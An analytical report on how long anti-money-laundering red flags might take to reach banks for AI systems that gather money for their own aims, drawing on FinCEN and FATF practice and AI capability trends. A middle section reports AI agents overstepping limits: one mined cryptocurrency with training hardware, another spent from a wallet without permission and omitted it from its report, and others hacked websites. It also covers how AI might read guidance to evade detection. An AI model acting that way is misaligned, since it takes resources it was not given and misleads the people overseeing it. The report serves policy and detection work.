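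FinCEN wants to judge programmes by measurable results more than by process, though Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) notes that their essential structure would stay the same. Supervisors would assess separately whether a bank has established a suitable programme and whether it carries it out. Greenberg Traurig's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) adds that banks would direct more attention to higher-risk customers. The main reforms it lists do not include a deadline for acting on an advisory.

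The effect on new rules could be good or bad. A bank that stopped reviewing thousands of pointless alerts would have staff free to write better rules. But a bank under pressure to show results might put off a rule for a scheme it had never seen among its customers, because the rule would produce few useful reports at first. Such delays would be a particular problem for new crimes.

### What machine learning changes

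Some monitoring systems learn from past data instead of following written rules. In Deloitte's survey, 56% of banks used transaction-monitoring models in 2025, up from 42% in 2023, although banks differ in what they call a model. Learning from past data could shorten or lengthen the delay, depending on the type of system.

A supervised model learns from past cases that people have labelled as suspicious or not. It can weigh dozens of signs together, but it first needs a substantial number of confirmed cases, according to the Dutch Banking Association's white paper *AI Machine learning in transaction monitoring*. A new scheme has few or none. Even for pig butchering, about 1,300 institutions filed 33,904 reports over more than two years after the alert, an average of only 26 each. A typical bank would have too few to train its own model.

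The labels may also be unreliable. Banks often use past SARs as examples of crime, but the white paper warns that there is no gold standard for labels. If analysts failed to recognise a scheme last year, its transactions are labelled innocent in the training data, and the model learns to ignore them.

An unsupervised model needs no labels. It flags customers whose behaviour is very unlike that of others, so it could have raised an alert on the savings customer in 2021, before any official list existed and without the bank first spending time writing a rule. But an analyst still has to work out why the customer is unusual, and without a description of the scheme she may decide that the customer is simply interested in cryptocurrency. The model would also miss a scheme whose payments look normal, such as a false invoice for the usual amount.

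Banks can't install such systems quickly. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large banks, has published a framework for moving to them, which covers how to validate the new system during the transition and how to explain its alerts. In Deloitte's survey, 22% of large banks named technical complexity as a significant challenge and 17% named rigid processes. The Dutch paper lists ease of implementation as an advantage of written rules and the many false alerts they produce as a disadvantage. For a single new red flag, a written rule is probably still faster.

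A bank might also use generative AI to read an advisory and draft the rule. That would save days at a stage that takes only a week or two, but the bank would still have to find data and review test cases, which is the slow part. An AI system that could reliably review past alerts would save more time. The April 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, and the agencies plan to ask banks for information about them.

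### Banks that wait for a software vendor

A small bank often buys its monitoring software and has nobody who can write a new rule for it, so it depends on the vendor to notice the advisory, write a rule and include it in an update. Suppose a vendor releases updates each January and July and needs three months to prepare a rule. For an alert published on 8 September 2023, the rule would be ready in December and reach banks in January 2024. If the work overran by six weeks, the rule would miss that update and banks would wait until July. Each bank would then need perhaps two more months to set its thresholds, so the total delay would be six months in the first case and a year in the second.

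One advantage of buying a rule is that the vendor can test a draft on data from many banks, if they allow it, and so find more true cases than any of them could alone. But the thresholds still need adjusting for each bank. TD Bank, which had far more resources than a community bank, adopted its vendor's standard rules in 2008 without considering whether they suited its products.

Small banks also have fewer people to check what they buy. Just over a third of the small banks in Deloitte's survey had brought their financial crime models under formal risk management, compared with more than two-thirds of the large ones. American supervisors also expect less of small banks. The 2026 guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets, and the OCC said in 2025 that community banks do not have to validate their models every year.

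Small banks can sometimes do without the software. A bank with 20,000 customers might see six people a week cash in savings early. An employee could get a weekly list of them from the deposit system, check it against outgoing wires and telephone anyone who had sent money to an exchange. With a daily list, she might reach some of them before the money left. The bank could start within days of reading the alert. At the same rate, a bank with ten million customers would have about 3,000 names a week to check.

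## Can red flags be written for AI actors when no case has been prosecuted?

FinCEN has published red flags before prosecutors had a case, so the lack of a prosecution does not rule out a list of them for AI systems that accumulate money. The lack of reported cases is a bigger problem. Only one known incident comes close to AI-controlled accumulation, and it seems to have ended before any bank could have seen it.

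The argument that such a list is impossible has three steps.

1. Officials distil typologies from reported and prosecuted cases.
2. Nobody has prosecuted a case of AI-controlled accumulation.
3. Therefore nobody can write a typology for it.

Step 2 appears to be true. Step 1 combines two requirements, reports and prosecutions, but the history of the earlier schemes supports only the first. The conclusion also goes further than the premises, because officials' usual practice doesn't show that they couldn't work differently.

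### Has an AI system gathered money yet?

There appears to be no public court record of a prosecution over money that an AI system gathered for its own aims. Courts have tried people over software that moved money, as in the Tornado Cash case, but prosecutors there charged a developer over his own conduct.

The closest incident involved ROME, an experimental AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself) from a lab associated with the Chinese company Alibaba. Its developers described it in a paper on 31 December 2025. According to Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment*, ROME took graphics processors set aside for its training and used them to mine cryptocurrency (earning new coins by doing calculations for a blockchain). It also opened a connection to an outside computer. Nobody had told it to do these things, and the researchers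 wrote that its task did not require them.

Live Science cautions that ROME did not consciously choose to mine. The behaviour was a side effect of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for good results. This would matter little to a bank, which would see the same coins sold for the same dollars. A more serious doubt is whether ROME gathered anything. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) describes only an attempt, which ended after alarms went off, and nobody seems to have reported any proceeds. ROME is therefore best counted as an attempt at AI-controlled accumulation, and only if "its own aims" can include behaviour learned in training.

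In another incident, on 26 June 2026, OpenAI gave an internal research model the job of updating a cryptocurrency trading app and running it on a test version of Ethereum, where transaction fees are paid in test tokens. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model had no funded wallet and failed to obtain free tokens, so it paid the fees from a wallet it had no permission to use. In its logged reasoning, the model considered whether this was allowed and concluded that it was acceptable because the tokens had no cash value. OpenAI wrote afterwards that a model might act on its own view of whether anyone would be harmed, without getting the owner's consent.

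The model spent tokens of little real value to finish a user's task, so this was not accumulation. But it left the spending out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it only on 25 September, 91 days later, in an audit of earlier runs. If the tokens had been worth something, the wallet's owner would have had to notice the loss on their own.

The better-known incidents of 2026 involved computer systems more than money. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a hacking test with their usual limits removed. Fortune (2026) points out that the models were not pursuing a goal they had chosen themselves. The non-profit Transluce reported in September that OpenAI agents had tried to hack public databases and an Australian government website to complete research tasks. By October, OpenAI's public list of such behaviour had 19 entries.

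None of these incidents came to light through a suspicious activity report (SAR), as far as the public accounts show. Alibaba's cloud firewall caught ROME, and OpenAI's staff found the wallet. AI developers are not generally financial institutions, so they have no duty to file SARs, and FinCEN would learn of an incident only if the developer or a journalist disclosed it. In September, after Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry has no clear standards for disclosing such behaviour, according to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*.

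The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that there are no others. A bank may also have reported a similar case without realising that no person was behind it, and because SARs are confidential, nobody outside government could find out.

### FinCEN does not wait for a conviction

FinCEN relies heavily on reports that no court has tested. In August 2025 it published an advisory on Chinese money-laundering networks that work for Mexican drug cartels. FinCEN released it with an analysis of 137,153 reports from 2020 to 2024, covering $312 billion of suspicious transactions, according to regreport.info's *Chinese money launderers in U.S., used by Mexico-based drug cartels* (2025).

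FinCEN's latest alert, from the end of October 2026, also rests on untested reports. FinCEN cited more than $8 billion in potentially suspicious wires and listed warning signs, but cautioned that SARs are investigative leads and do not establish criminal wrongdoing, according to The Hans India's *US warns of risks in overseas money transfers*. FinCEN also published red flags before arrests in some earlier schemes. It published its red flag for mixers nine months before federal agents arrested the operator of Helix, and it issued its 2022 alert on Russia when it had seen no widespread evasion.

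If red flags could be written only after a prosecution, there might never be any for AI-controlled accumulation. Smarak Swain, co-chair of the FATF working group on money-laundering risks, argued in a personal article, *Global governance gap* (2026), that traditional laws struggle to assign human liability when AI agents move money through several countries in seconds, and that prosecutors would also struggle to prove a guilty mind. He was writing about criminals who use agents, so there is at least a person to look for. If an AI system gathered money that nobody had asked it to gather, prosecutors could perhaps charge a developer with negligence or with running an unlicensed business. The trial would mostly be about what the developer knew, and a bank might learn little from it about how the money moved.

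Writing red flags without reported cases is harder than writing them without prosecutions. FATF's latest report on scam compounds draws on more than 100 case studies, while the only recorded case of AI-controlled accumulation is a failed attempt, ROME. Banks using a list based on ROME alone would watch for income from cryptocurrency mining, which thousands of honest miners also have.

### What FATF wrote without cases

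FATF has already tried to describe crimes by AI agents in advance. It held a roundtable on AI at its June 2025 meetings, and its plenary approved a "horizon scan", a survey of possible future risks, in the week ending 24 October. *5 Key Takeaways from the FATF Horizon Scan Report on Deepfakes*, from the identity-verification company Shufti, gives the only exact publication date, 22 December 2025. The process therefore took about six months, which is quick for FATF.

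The two parts of FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* are good evidence that red flags depend on cases. The part on deepfakes describes real frauds, including a fake news broadcast that promoted shares in a fraudulent company, and lists signs that national financial intelligence units (FIUs) look for, most of which are in FinCEN's 2024 deepfake alert. The part on newer technology has four scenarios and no red flags.

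A criminal runs each of the four scenarios. In one, he uses AI to produce false invoices that make stolen money look like business income. In two others, AI agents move money in small amounts through many accounts. In the last, a specialist in evading sanctions uses an AI adviser to choose countries with weak controls. FATF says several scenarios come from real cases but does not say which.

FATF defines AI agents as systems that make decisions and act "without human intervention". It therefore accepts that software can act alone, but assumes that a person has set its purpose. FATF makes the same assumption even about General AI, its term for a system with broad, human-like reasoning. It calls this technology "still-theoretical" and worries about what would happen if criminals had it. Two months after publication, Swain called it "still under development", which suggests that it is closer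 to existing.

The scan looks sparse next to a real red-flag list. The table compares the scan's part on AI agents with Mondaq's summary of FinCEN's September 2026 alert on scam centres.

| | FATF on AI agents | FinCEN on scam centres |
|---|---|---|
| Signs a bank could look for | None specific to agents | 16, in three groups |
| Evidence | Four scenarios, some from unnamed cases | Named cases, including Huione Group |
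| Scale | Millions of dollars a month in one scenario | $7.2 billion in reported US losses in 2025 |
| Instruction for SARs | None | Key term "FIN-2026-SCAMCENTERS" |

The comparison is a little unfair, since FATF called its horizon scan "rapid" and "initial" and meant it to raise awareness. Some regulators have nevertheless passed it on as practical guidance. In January, the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission told gambling companies in *FATF release AI and Deepfake Horizon Scan* (2026) that the scan "contains typologies and flags". The part on deepfakes does, but a casino trying to recognise an AI agent among its players would find only descriptions of how criminals might use one. Singapore's Ministry of Law sent the scan to the dealers it regulates on 26 March 2026, three months after publication, according to its *FATF Publications* (2026).

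One detection method in the scan could partly replace real cases. In a footnote, FATF mentions using synthetic data, meaning artificial records that resemble real ones, to test how agents behave. Suppose a bank builds a copy of its payment system with 1,000 invented customers, gives an AI agent control of ten accounts and $10,000, and tells it to increase the money. The bank could record every payment and compare the agent's payments with those of its real customers. If the agent's accounts differed consistently, such as by paying one another at regular intervals, the bank would have a candidate red flag without waiting for a crime.

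The main weakness of such a test is that the researchers choose the system's goal. A system pursuing its own goal might accumulate money more slowly or by another method. The results would also describe only the model tested, and a newer one might behave differently. Still, the test would give officials more evidence than a scenario, and they could publish the results as provisional.

### Do the existing flags already cover AI systems?

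Another reply is that officials don't need new flags, because many existing ones describe what happens in an account, regardless of who is responsible. An account that receives money from strangers and empties within the hour looks the same whether a person or a program controls it. A bank also doesn't have to identify the crime before it files a SAR. On this view, an AI system that used mule accounts would set off the same alerts as the criminals who use them now.

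This reply is good where an AI system copies existing crimes, but much weaker where the system earns money in ordinary ways. Suppose an AI system sells translations through a website, receives 40 payments a month of about $150 each, and leaves the roughly $6,000 in the account. The account would look like that of a freelance translator who saves a lot, and no red flag for money mules or rapid transfers would apply.

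Many flags do depend on who is acting. FinCEN's (2025) advisory on Chinese networks describes their money mules partly by background, noting that they include members of diaspora communities and, increasingly, Chinese students at American universities. Other flags require staff to compare a payment with the customer's job, age or history. If an AI system used a real person's account, staff would compare its payments with the profile of that person, who might know nothing about them. That could expose the system quickly if the person was a pensioner with a small income, but not if the person was a trader.

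Legitimate use of AI also makes red flags harder to write. Suppose 5,000 of a bank's customers let AI assistants pay their bills and move their savings, and in one other account an AI system is moving money without anyone's instructions. A rule that looked for rapid payments throughout the night might flag all 5,001 accounts, because payment records don't show whether a person authorised the payments.

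Staff could, however, ask the account holders. The 5,000 customers could confirm that they had set up an assistant and say roughly what it was for, but the owner of the remaining account could not. A useful new red flag might therefore be an account holder who can't explain who or what is directing the payments. The reason for suspicion is clear without a prosecuted case, though honest customers who had forgotten an old subscription or a trading app would be flagged too.

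### Would a public list help the systems it describes?

FATF warned in the scan that AI could use typology reports and other official guidance to learn how to avoid detection. Criminals can already read these documents, but AI could read all of them and apply them more consistently. If the warning is right, a detailed list of red flags for AI systems could lose its value soon after publication.

The warning is a reason to be careful about some details, but not to publish nothing. The flags for mule accounts and rapid transfers have been public for years, so leaving them out of a new document would not hide them from a system that could read the old ones. It would mostly hurt banks that had not read them. Officials have more reason to restrict signs that are new and easy to change. FinCEN can already send sensitive advisories only to selected institutions, though small banks would be the least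 likely to receive them.

The warning also applies only to a system that is trying to avoid detection. Nothing in the public accounts of ROME or the OpenAI wallet suggests that either system had studied financial guidance. The omission in the OpenAI model's final report is a more practical concern, because a bank that asked an AI assistant to explain payments the assistant had made might get an incomplete answer.

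### What officials have said about AI agents

Official statements since the scan still describe AI as a tool for criminals. When FATF approved the scan in October 2025, it warned that criminals could exploit AI agents. Its February 2026 paper on online fraud discussed fraudsters who use AI to improve their methods, according to CMS's *FATF warnings on risks of cyber enabled fraud*.

In May, Australia's FIU, AUSTRAC, wrote that AI was likely to become an "accelerant" for people who finance weapons programmes. Its chief executive, Brendan Thomas, said criminals were using AI as part of their "money laundering toolkit", according to PYMNTS's *Australia Warns That AI Could Accelerate Financial Crime* (2026). He added that technology was in some cases automating laundering techniques once done by hand. This automation comes close to FATF's scenarios, but the criminals still choose the goal.

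FATF had chances to return to the subject. In June it agreed to publish several typology reports on emerging risks, and US Treasury's *Financial Action Task Force's June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026) lists online gaming and underground banking as examples. At the end of the October plenary, FATF president Giles Thomson spoke about AI that makes impersonation more convincing, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. No FIU or international body appears to have published red flags for AI systems that act on their own aims.

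The title of a recent FinCEN alert could easily mislead a compliance officer searching for red flags for AI actors. FinCEN issued its "Alert on Risks Associated with Foreign-Agent-Directed Transactions" on 29 or 30 October 2026 (accounts differ). The "agent" is an overseas business that tells an American money-transfer company to pay a third party, as The National Law Review's *MSB Compliance* explains, and the alert has nothing to do with software. Newsroom America's *FinCEN Issues Alert and Notice to Support New Fraud Prevention Measures* (2026) places it among measures against fraud in Minnesota.

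A bank that handles such a payment may still know little about who ordered it, who will receive it or what it is for. FinCEN had not established that the $8 billion in wires was criminal, but it described the arrangement and asked institutions to identify it clearly in their reports. It could treat payments directed by unidentified software in much the same way.

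## How soon could indicators of AI-controlled accumulation reach compliance teams?

If AI systems began gathering money for themselves in January 2027, and officials and banks responded at their usual pace, a large American bank might have a working monitoring rule for it in late 2032. A dramatic public incident could shorten the wait to about a year. If officials prepared provisional indicators in advance, banks could be using them before the first case. These estimates depend on a few earlier schemes and, even more, on the date chosen as the start of the delay.

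### How long did the earlier schemes take?

The table gives each lag in months, starting with the shortest publication lag. Where the evidence gives only the year of onset, the count starts in the middle of that year.

| Scheme | Onset | First red-flag list | Publication lag | First FATF or Egmont list | International lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of the 2022 sanctions on Russia | February 2022 (invasion) | March 2022 | Under 1 | None known | |
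| Pandemic unemployment fraud | March 2020 (expanded benefits) | July 2020 | 3 | None known | |
| Pig butchering | January 2021 (American cases) | September 2023 | 32 | November 2023 (online fraud in general) or November 2026 | 2, or at least 38 |
| Business email compromise | October 2013 | September 2016 | 35 | July 2019 | 34 |
| Guarantee marketplaces | August 2021 | September 2026 | 61 | None known | |
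| Deepfake fraud | 2019 | November 2024 | 64 | December 2025 | 13 |
| Ransomware paid in bitcoin | September 2013 | October 2020 | 85 | March 2023 | 29 |
| Mixers | About 2011 | May 2019 | 94 | September 2020 | 16 |
| Payroll fraud through shell companies | 2015 | August 2023 | 97 | None known | |

Excluding the two crisis cases, whose delays are measured from a political event, the other seven delays range from 32 to 97 months, with a median of 64 months. Including the crisis cases would lower the median only to 61 months, but the range would start at 11 days.

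The median international lag is 29 months if a list has to be specifically about pig butchering. Counting FATF's 2023 report on online fraud reduces it to 16 months.

Most of the schemes have more than one defensible starting date. The next table recalculates the publication lags from the earliest and latest ones.

| Scheme | Earliest start | Start used above | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pig butchering | 92 (China, 2016) | 32 | 24 (first FBI warning) |
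| Business email compromise | 86 (complaints from 2009) | 35 | 33 (first public warning) |
| Guarantee marketplaces | 61 | 61 | 26 (Elliptic's report) |
| Deepfake fraud | 70 (January 2019) | 64 | 16 (banks' reports begin to rise) |
| Ransomware | 370 (floppy disks, 1989) | 85 | 58 (SamSam) |
| Mixers | 100 (January 2011) | 94 | 58 (Helix) |
| Payroll fraud | 103 (January 2015) | 97 | 92 (December 2015) |
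| **Median** | **92** | **64** | **33** |

The median delay is almost three times as long with the earliest dates as with the latest. Removing any one scheme changes it much less. The median is 64 months for all seven schemes, and for the remaining six it ranges from about 63 months without payroll fraud to about 75 without pig butchering.

If an eighth scheme were drawn at random from the same population as these seven, its delay would have a 75% chance of falling between 32 and 97 months, with equal chances of being shorter or longer. But AI-controlled accumulation is not a random draw, and the seven are not a fair sample, because they exclude schemes that still have no list and FinCEN wrote all seven first lists. The schemes also overlap, since ransomware gangs use mixers and pig-butchering gangs hire launderers through guarantee marketplaces, so there are fewer than seven independent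 cases.

### Three possible paths

The delay before a bank can act is the publication lag plus the implementation lag. The estimates below use an implementation lag of three months in the fast case, six in the middle case and 21 in the slow case, which applies to a large bank that lacks the necessary data.

| Path | Clock starts | Months to a list (fast / middle / slow) | Months to a working rule (fast / middle / slow) |
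|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | First documented case | 32 / 64 / 97 | 35 / 70 / 118 |
| Crisis | Public incident | 1 / 6 / 15 | 4 / 12 / 36 |
| Advance | Officials start work | 6 / 12 / 18 | 9 / 18 / 39 |

**Ordinary path.** Suppose a bank closes an account in January 2027 because the owner cannot explain who is directing the payments. Over the next two years, a few exchanges and AI developers see similar cases, but nobody connects them. With the median publication lag, FinCEN would issue a list in May 2032 and the bank would have a rule in November 2032. The fast and slow versions give December 2029 and November 2036. In the middle case, a bank that waited for FATF's list would have its rule 29 months later, in April 2035.

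These dates would be earlier if the onset has already happened. ROME, the Alibaba-linked agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency, became public in December 2025. If that attempt counts as the onset, the middle estimate for a working rule moves to October 2031.

**Crisis path.** Suppose instead that in March 2028 a newspaper reports that an AI system has collected $30 million in 200 accounts, and the Treasury makes the case a priority. FinCEN took almost six months to publish red flags after Hurricane Katrina and six to revise its ransomware list after the Colonial Pipeline attack. If a list again took six months and implementation took another six, banks would have rules in place in March 2029.

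Indicators could reach compliance teams quickly only if FinCEN can reuse existing red flags. The executive order of May 2026 on unlawful employment gave the Treasury 60 days to publish red flags, according to Mondaq (2026). FinCEN issued its advisory 43 days before the deadline, but it could build on an older notice. For AI systems, FinCEN could reuse its flags for mule accounts and false identities, but it has none for an account in which software quietly saves its own earnings. A slower release would resemble the warnings on Russian export controls, where banks waited 15 months for the customs codes that made screening practical.

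The crisis path also starts only when the public hears of the incident. OpenAI took 91 days to discover that one of its models had spent tokens from a wallet without permission, and a system that hid its money might go unnoticed for years. The incident would probably also have to involve money, since the hacking incidents of 2026 received much attention but no financial red flags for AI systems seem to have followed.

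On the advance path, officials could start before there are any cases. If they spent six months testing AI agents on simulated accounts and six months drafting and clearing a document, provisional indicators would appear after a year, and banks would have rules after 18 months. Work that began in January 2027 would produce rules by July 2028. If the first real case came in January 2029, the rules would be in place six months before it. If it came in January 2027, they would be in place 18 months after it, which is still far better than 70 months.

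The only precedent for this path is FinCEN's March 2022 alert on Russia, but FinCEN already knew the methods it was warning about. Provisional indicators might describe the wrong behaviour, and banks might ignore them because a rule that produces no true cases is hard to test and harder to justify on a fixed budget.

All three paths depend on a list containing something monitoring software can detect. If the list for AI systems resembled the deepfake list, most of its indicators would go to staff who open accounts, and the monitoring rule might never be written.

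### Would AI take longer than the earlier schemes?

Official guidance has generally taken longer for schemes that leave no victim to complain. Nobody reports a loss when a mixer hides a payment, a shell company pays wages in cash or a marketplace introduces a launderer to a scam operator. The publication lags for those three schemes were 94, 97 and 61 months. The lags for the four schemes whose victims could complain were 32, 35, 64 and 85 months, with a median of about 50. An AI system that sold translations would also leave no victims. If its lag matched the 94-month median of the victimless schemes, the ordinary path would take 100 months, more than eight years.

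Seven cases are too few to prove that complaints shorten the delay. Ransomware victims knew at once what had happened to them, yet banks waited longer for the red-flag list on ransomware than for the one on guarantee marketplaces.

The lack of a human suspect would cause difficulty later, because an investigation with nobody to charge may not produce a case study for FinCEN to use. Detectives could still question the developer and the account owner.

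There is also reason to expect a faster response. FATF held its roundtable on AI in June 2025, six months before ROME became public, so officials were paying attention before the first known attempt. That does not guarantee prompt guidance, though, since FATF defined mixers in 2014 and FinCEN did not publish a red flag for them until almost five years later.

Developers' logs are a stronger reason for optimism. Police had to pursue the operator of Bitcoin Fog for years to learn how his service worked, whereas OpenAI could read its model's reasoning about the wallet in its logs. Such a log records the time of every payment and shows what the system was trying to do, so analysts would start with a confirmed case. But developers have logs only for systems that run on their own computers. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it elsewhere, and the developer would then have no logs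 to share.

The ordinary path seems likely to take longer than the median, because scattered cases without victims are easy to miss. After a public incident, logs could help FinCEN write its list sooner than in earlier crises if the system ran on a developer's computers and the developer shared the logs.

### What AI might be able to do by then

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the software tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, according to METR (2026). The table shows how much it would grow over each middle estimate at that rate and at a hypothetical slower rate of one doubling a year.

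| Delay | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling once a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (crisis path) | 7 times | 2 times |
| 18 months (advance path) | 18 times | 3 times |
| 70 months (ordinary path) | About 80,000 times | 57 times |

The 80,000-fold increase is not a forecast, because it would turn a one-hour task into about 40 years of full-time work, and a trend measured over roughly three years can't support a projection for the next six. But even at the slower rate, by the time a list reached banks through the ordinary path, AI systems would be able to handle tasks 57 times as long as they could when the first case appeared.

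The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the task lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's calculation to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while the task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rework did not test whether METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that could also change the doubling time.

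The most serious objection is that these tasks are tidier than real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the benchmark with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own use of AI. He estimates that AI can complete real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate, after an adjustment in OpenAI's favour. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

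A fixed 33-fold gap would not change the comparison much, because it equals about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's rate. But Naam also argues the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real task length rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If he is right, the slower column of the table is the better guide.

Other recent evidence suggests faster progress. In November, METR reported that benchmark scores for Anthropic's internal models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder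 to measure.

Task length would be only a rough guide to financial ability even if everyone agreed on the numbers. OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring the training of models to 25% for writing the code that runs them. Nobody seems to have published a comparable rate for opening a bank account or finding customers.

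Accumulating money may also not require long tasks. A system that sold 40 translations a month would need to do each one well, but none would take a human translator more than a few hours. Other obstacles have little to do with task length. A bank may ask for live video, a customer may want to speak to someone, and trading requires starting capital. Measuring task length also doesn't show whether a system would try to keep what it earned.

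Faster systems would also leave less time to react to each payment. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* describes how a misconfigured AI wallet manager could split money among dozens of addresses and move it across several blockchains before its operator noticed. TRM Labs sells tracing software, so it has an interest in the warning, but in some cases pig-butchering money already leaves the financial system within minutes. A monitoring rule that led to a review the next day would help investigators but rarely stop the money.

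Rapid AI progress also affects which indicators to choose. A bank might need six months to install a rule, and at METR's rate the length of tasks AI systems can complete would grow by a factor of about 2.6 in that time. An indicator based on a habit of current systems, such as paying at exact intervals, could be out of date before the rule was running. An account holder's inability to say what is directing the payments would remain suspicious however capable the system became.

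### What could shorten the delay?

FinCEN could issue a key term before publishing a list of red flags, as it did early in the pandemic. Normally it publishes the two together. In June 2026, for example, its unlawful-employment advisory came with the term "FINANCIALINTEGRITY-2026-A002", according to ICBA's *Federal agencies issue advisories on immigration status* (2026).

The earlier schemes give a rough idea of how much time an early key term might save. FinCEN's studies of elder exploitation and cheque fraud followed its warnings by 22 and 19 months. Suppose FinCEN had issued a key term the first time any official body spoke or acted publicly on a scheme, and then needed 20 months to collect reports and write a list of red flags.

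| Scheme | Actual gap (months) | Gap with an early key term | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 76 | 20 | 56 |
| Mixers | 59 | 20 | 39 |
| Business email compromise | 33 | 20 | 13 |
| Pig butchering | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Deepfake fraud | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A key term would save a median of 13 months, with the largest savings for the slowest schemes. If guidance on AI-controlled accumulation would otherwise be slow, a key term could save several years. The calculation is generous because it assumes banks can recognise the scheme from a short description. FinCEN could ask banks to use the term when an account seems to be controlled by software and the holder can't explain it. No agency or industry group appears to have publicly proposed such a term.

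AI developers could also send incident reports to FinCEN or another financial intelligence unit. Suppose a developer finds that an agent has moved money through three wallets, and reports the addresses, dates and amounts. FinCEN finds in its files that an exchange filed a suspicious activity report on one of the wallets two months earlier, describing a customer who traded at odd hours. The developer's report would turn that vague report into a confirmed case, with records of how the account behaved.

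Nobody seems to have formally proposed this arrangement either, but there are related ideas. Participants in FATF's 2025 roundtable wanted closer partnerships between public authorities and private firms, and FATF counts technology providers among those firms. OpenAI has proposed that AI developers publicly disclose signs that their systems are speeding up their own development. According to the Russian report, this proposal concerns research, but the same kind of reporting could cover unauthorised payments.

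Voluntary reports would probably be incomplete. Naam complains that Anthropic required METR to redact the most compelling evidence from its November report, even though Anthropic had agreed to the investigation. A company might be even less willing to tell a government agency that its product had taken someone's money. Legal protection for prompt reports could help, like the credit OFAC gives ransomware victims.

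Trial indicators are closest to something officials already suggest, the synthetic-data tests in the horizon scan. FATF recommends that banks use these tests to defend against criminals' agents. It does not propose using the results to write red flags, but that would be a small further step.

Such tests would have to include agents that try to look ordinary. FATF expects that launderers could train a model on normal customer transactions, such as payroll, and use it to generate payments with the same statistical pattern. If an indicator caught eight of ten simulated accounts when the agent had no instructions about secrecy, but only two of ten when the agent was told to imitate a payroll, officials would know the indicator worked mainly against agents that were not trying to hide. They could still publish it, with that limit stated, and repeat the test on each new generation of models.

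Banks could shorten their part of the delay by starting to look for the data they need before the list of red flags appears. News of an advisory already travels quickly. In September 2016, *Whale and Spear Phishing Examples and Red Flags* (Pogach, 2016), a post from the credit union trade association NAFCU, summarised the first advisory on business email compromise for members six days after FinCEN issued it. Finding the data takes much longer, and a new feed between two of a bank's systems can take up to a year.

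The missing data for AI systems would probably be a record of whether each payment was authorised by a person who logged in, a scheduled instruction, or software the customer had given access. A bank could start sending that record to its monitoring system now, because it would also help with ordinary account takeovers. If the feed were ready when the list came out, the slow estimate for implementation would fall from 21 months to about nine.
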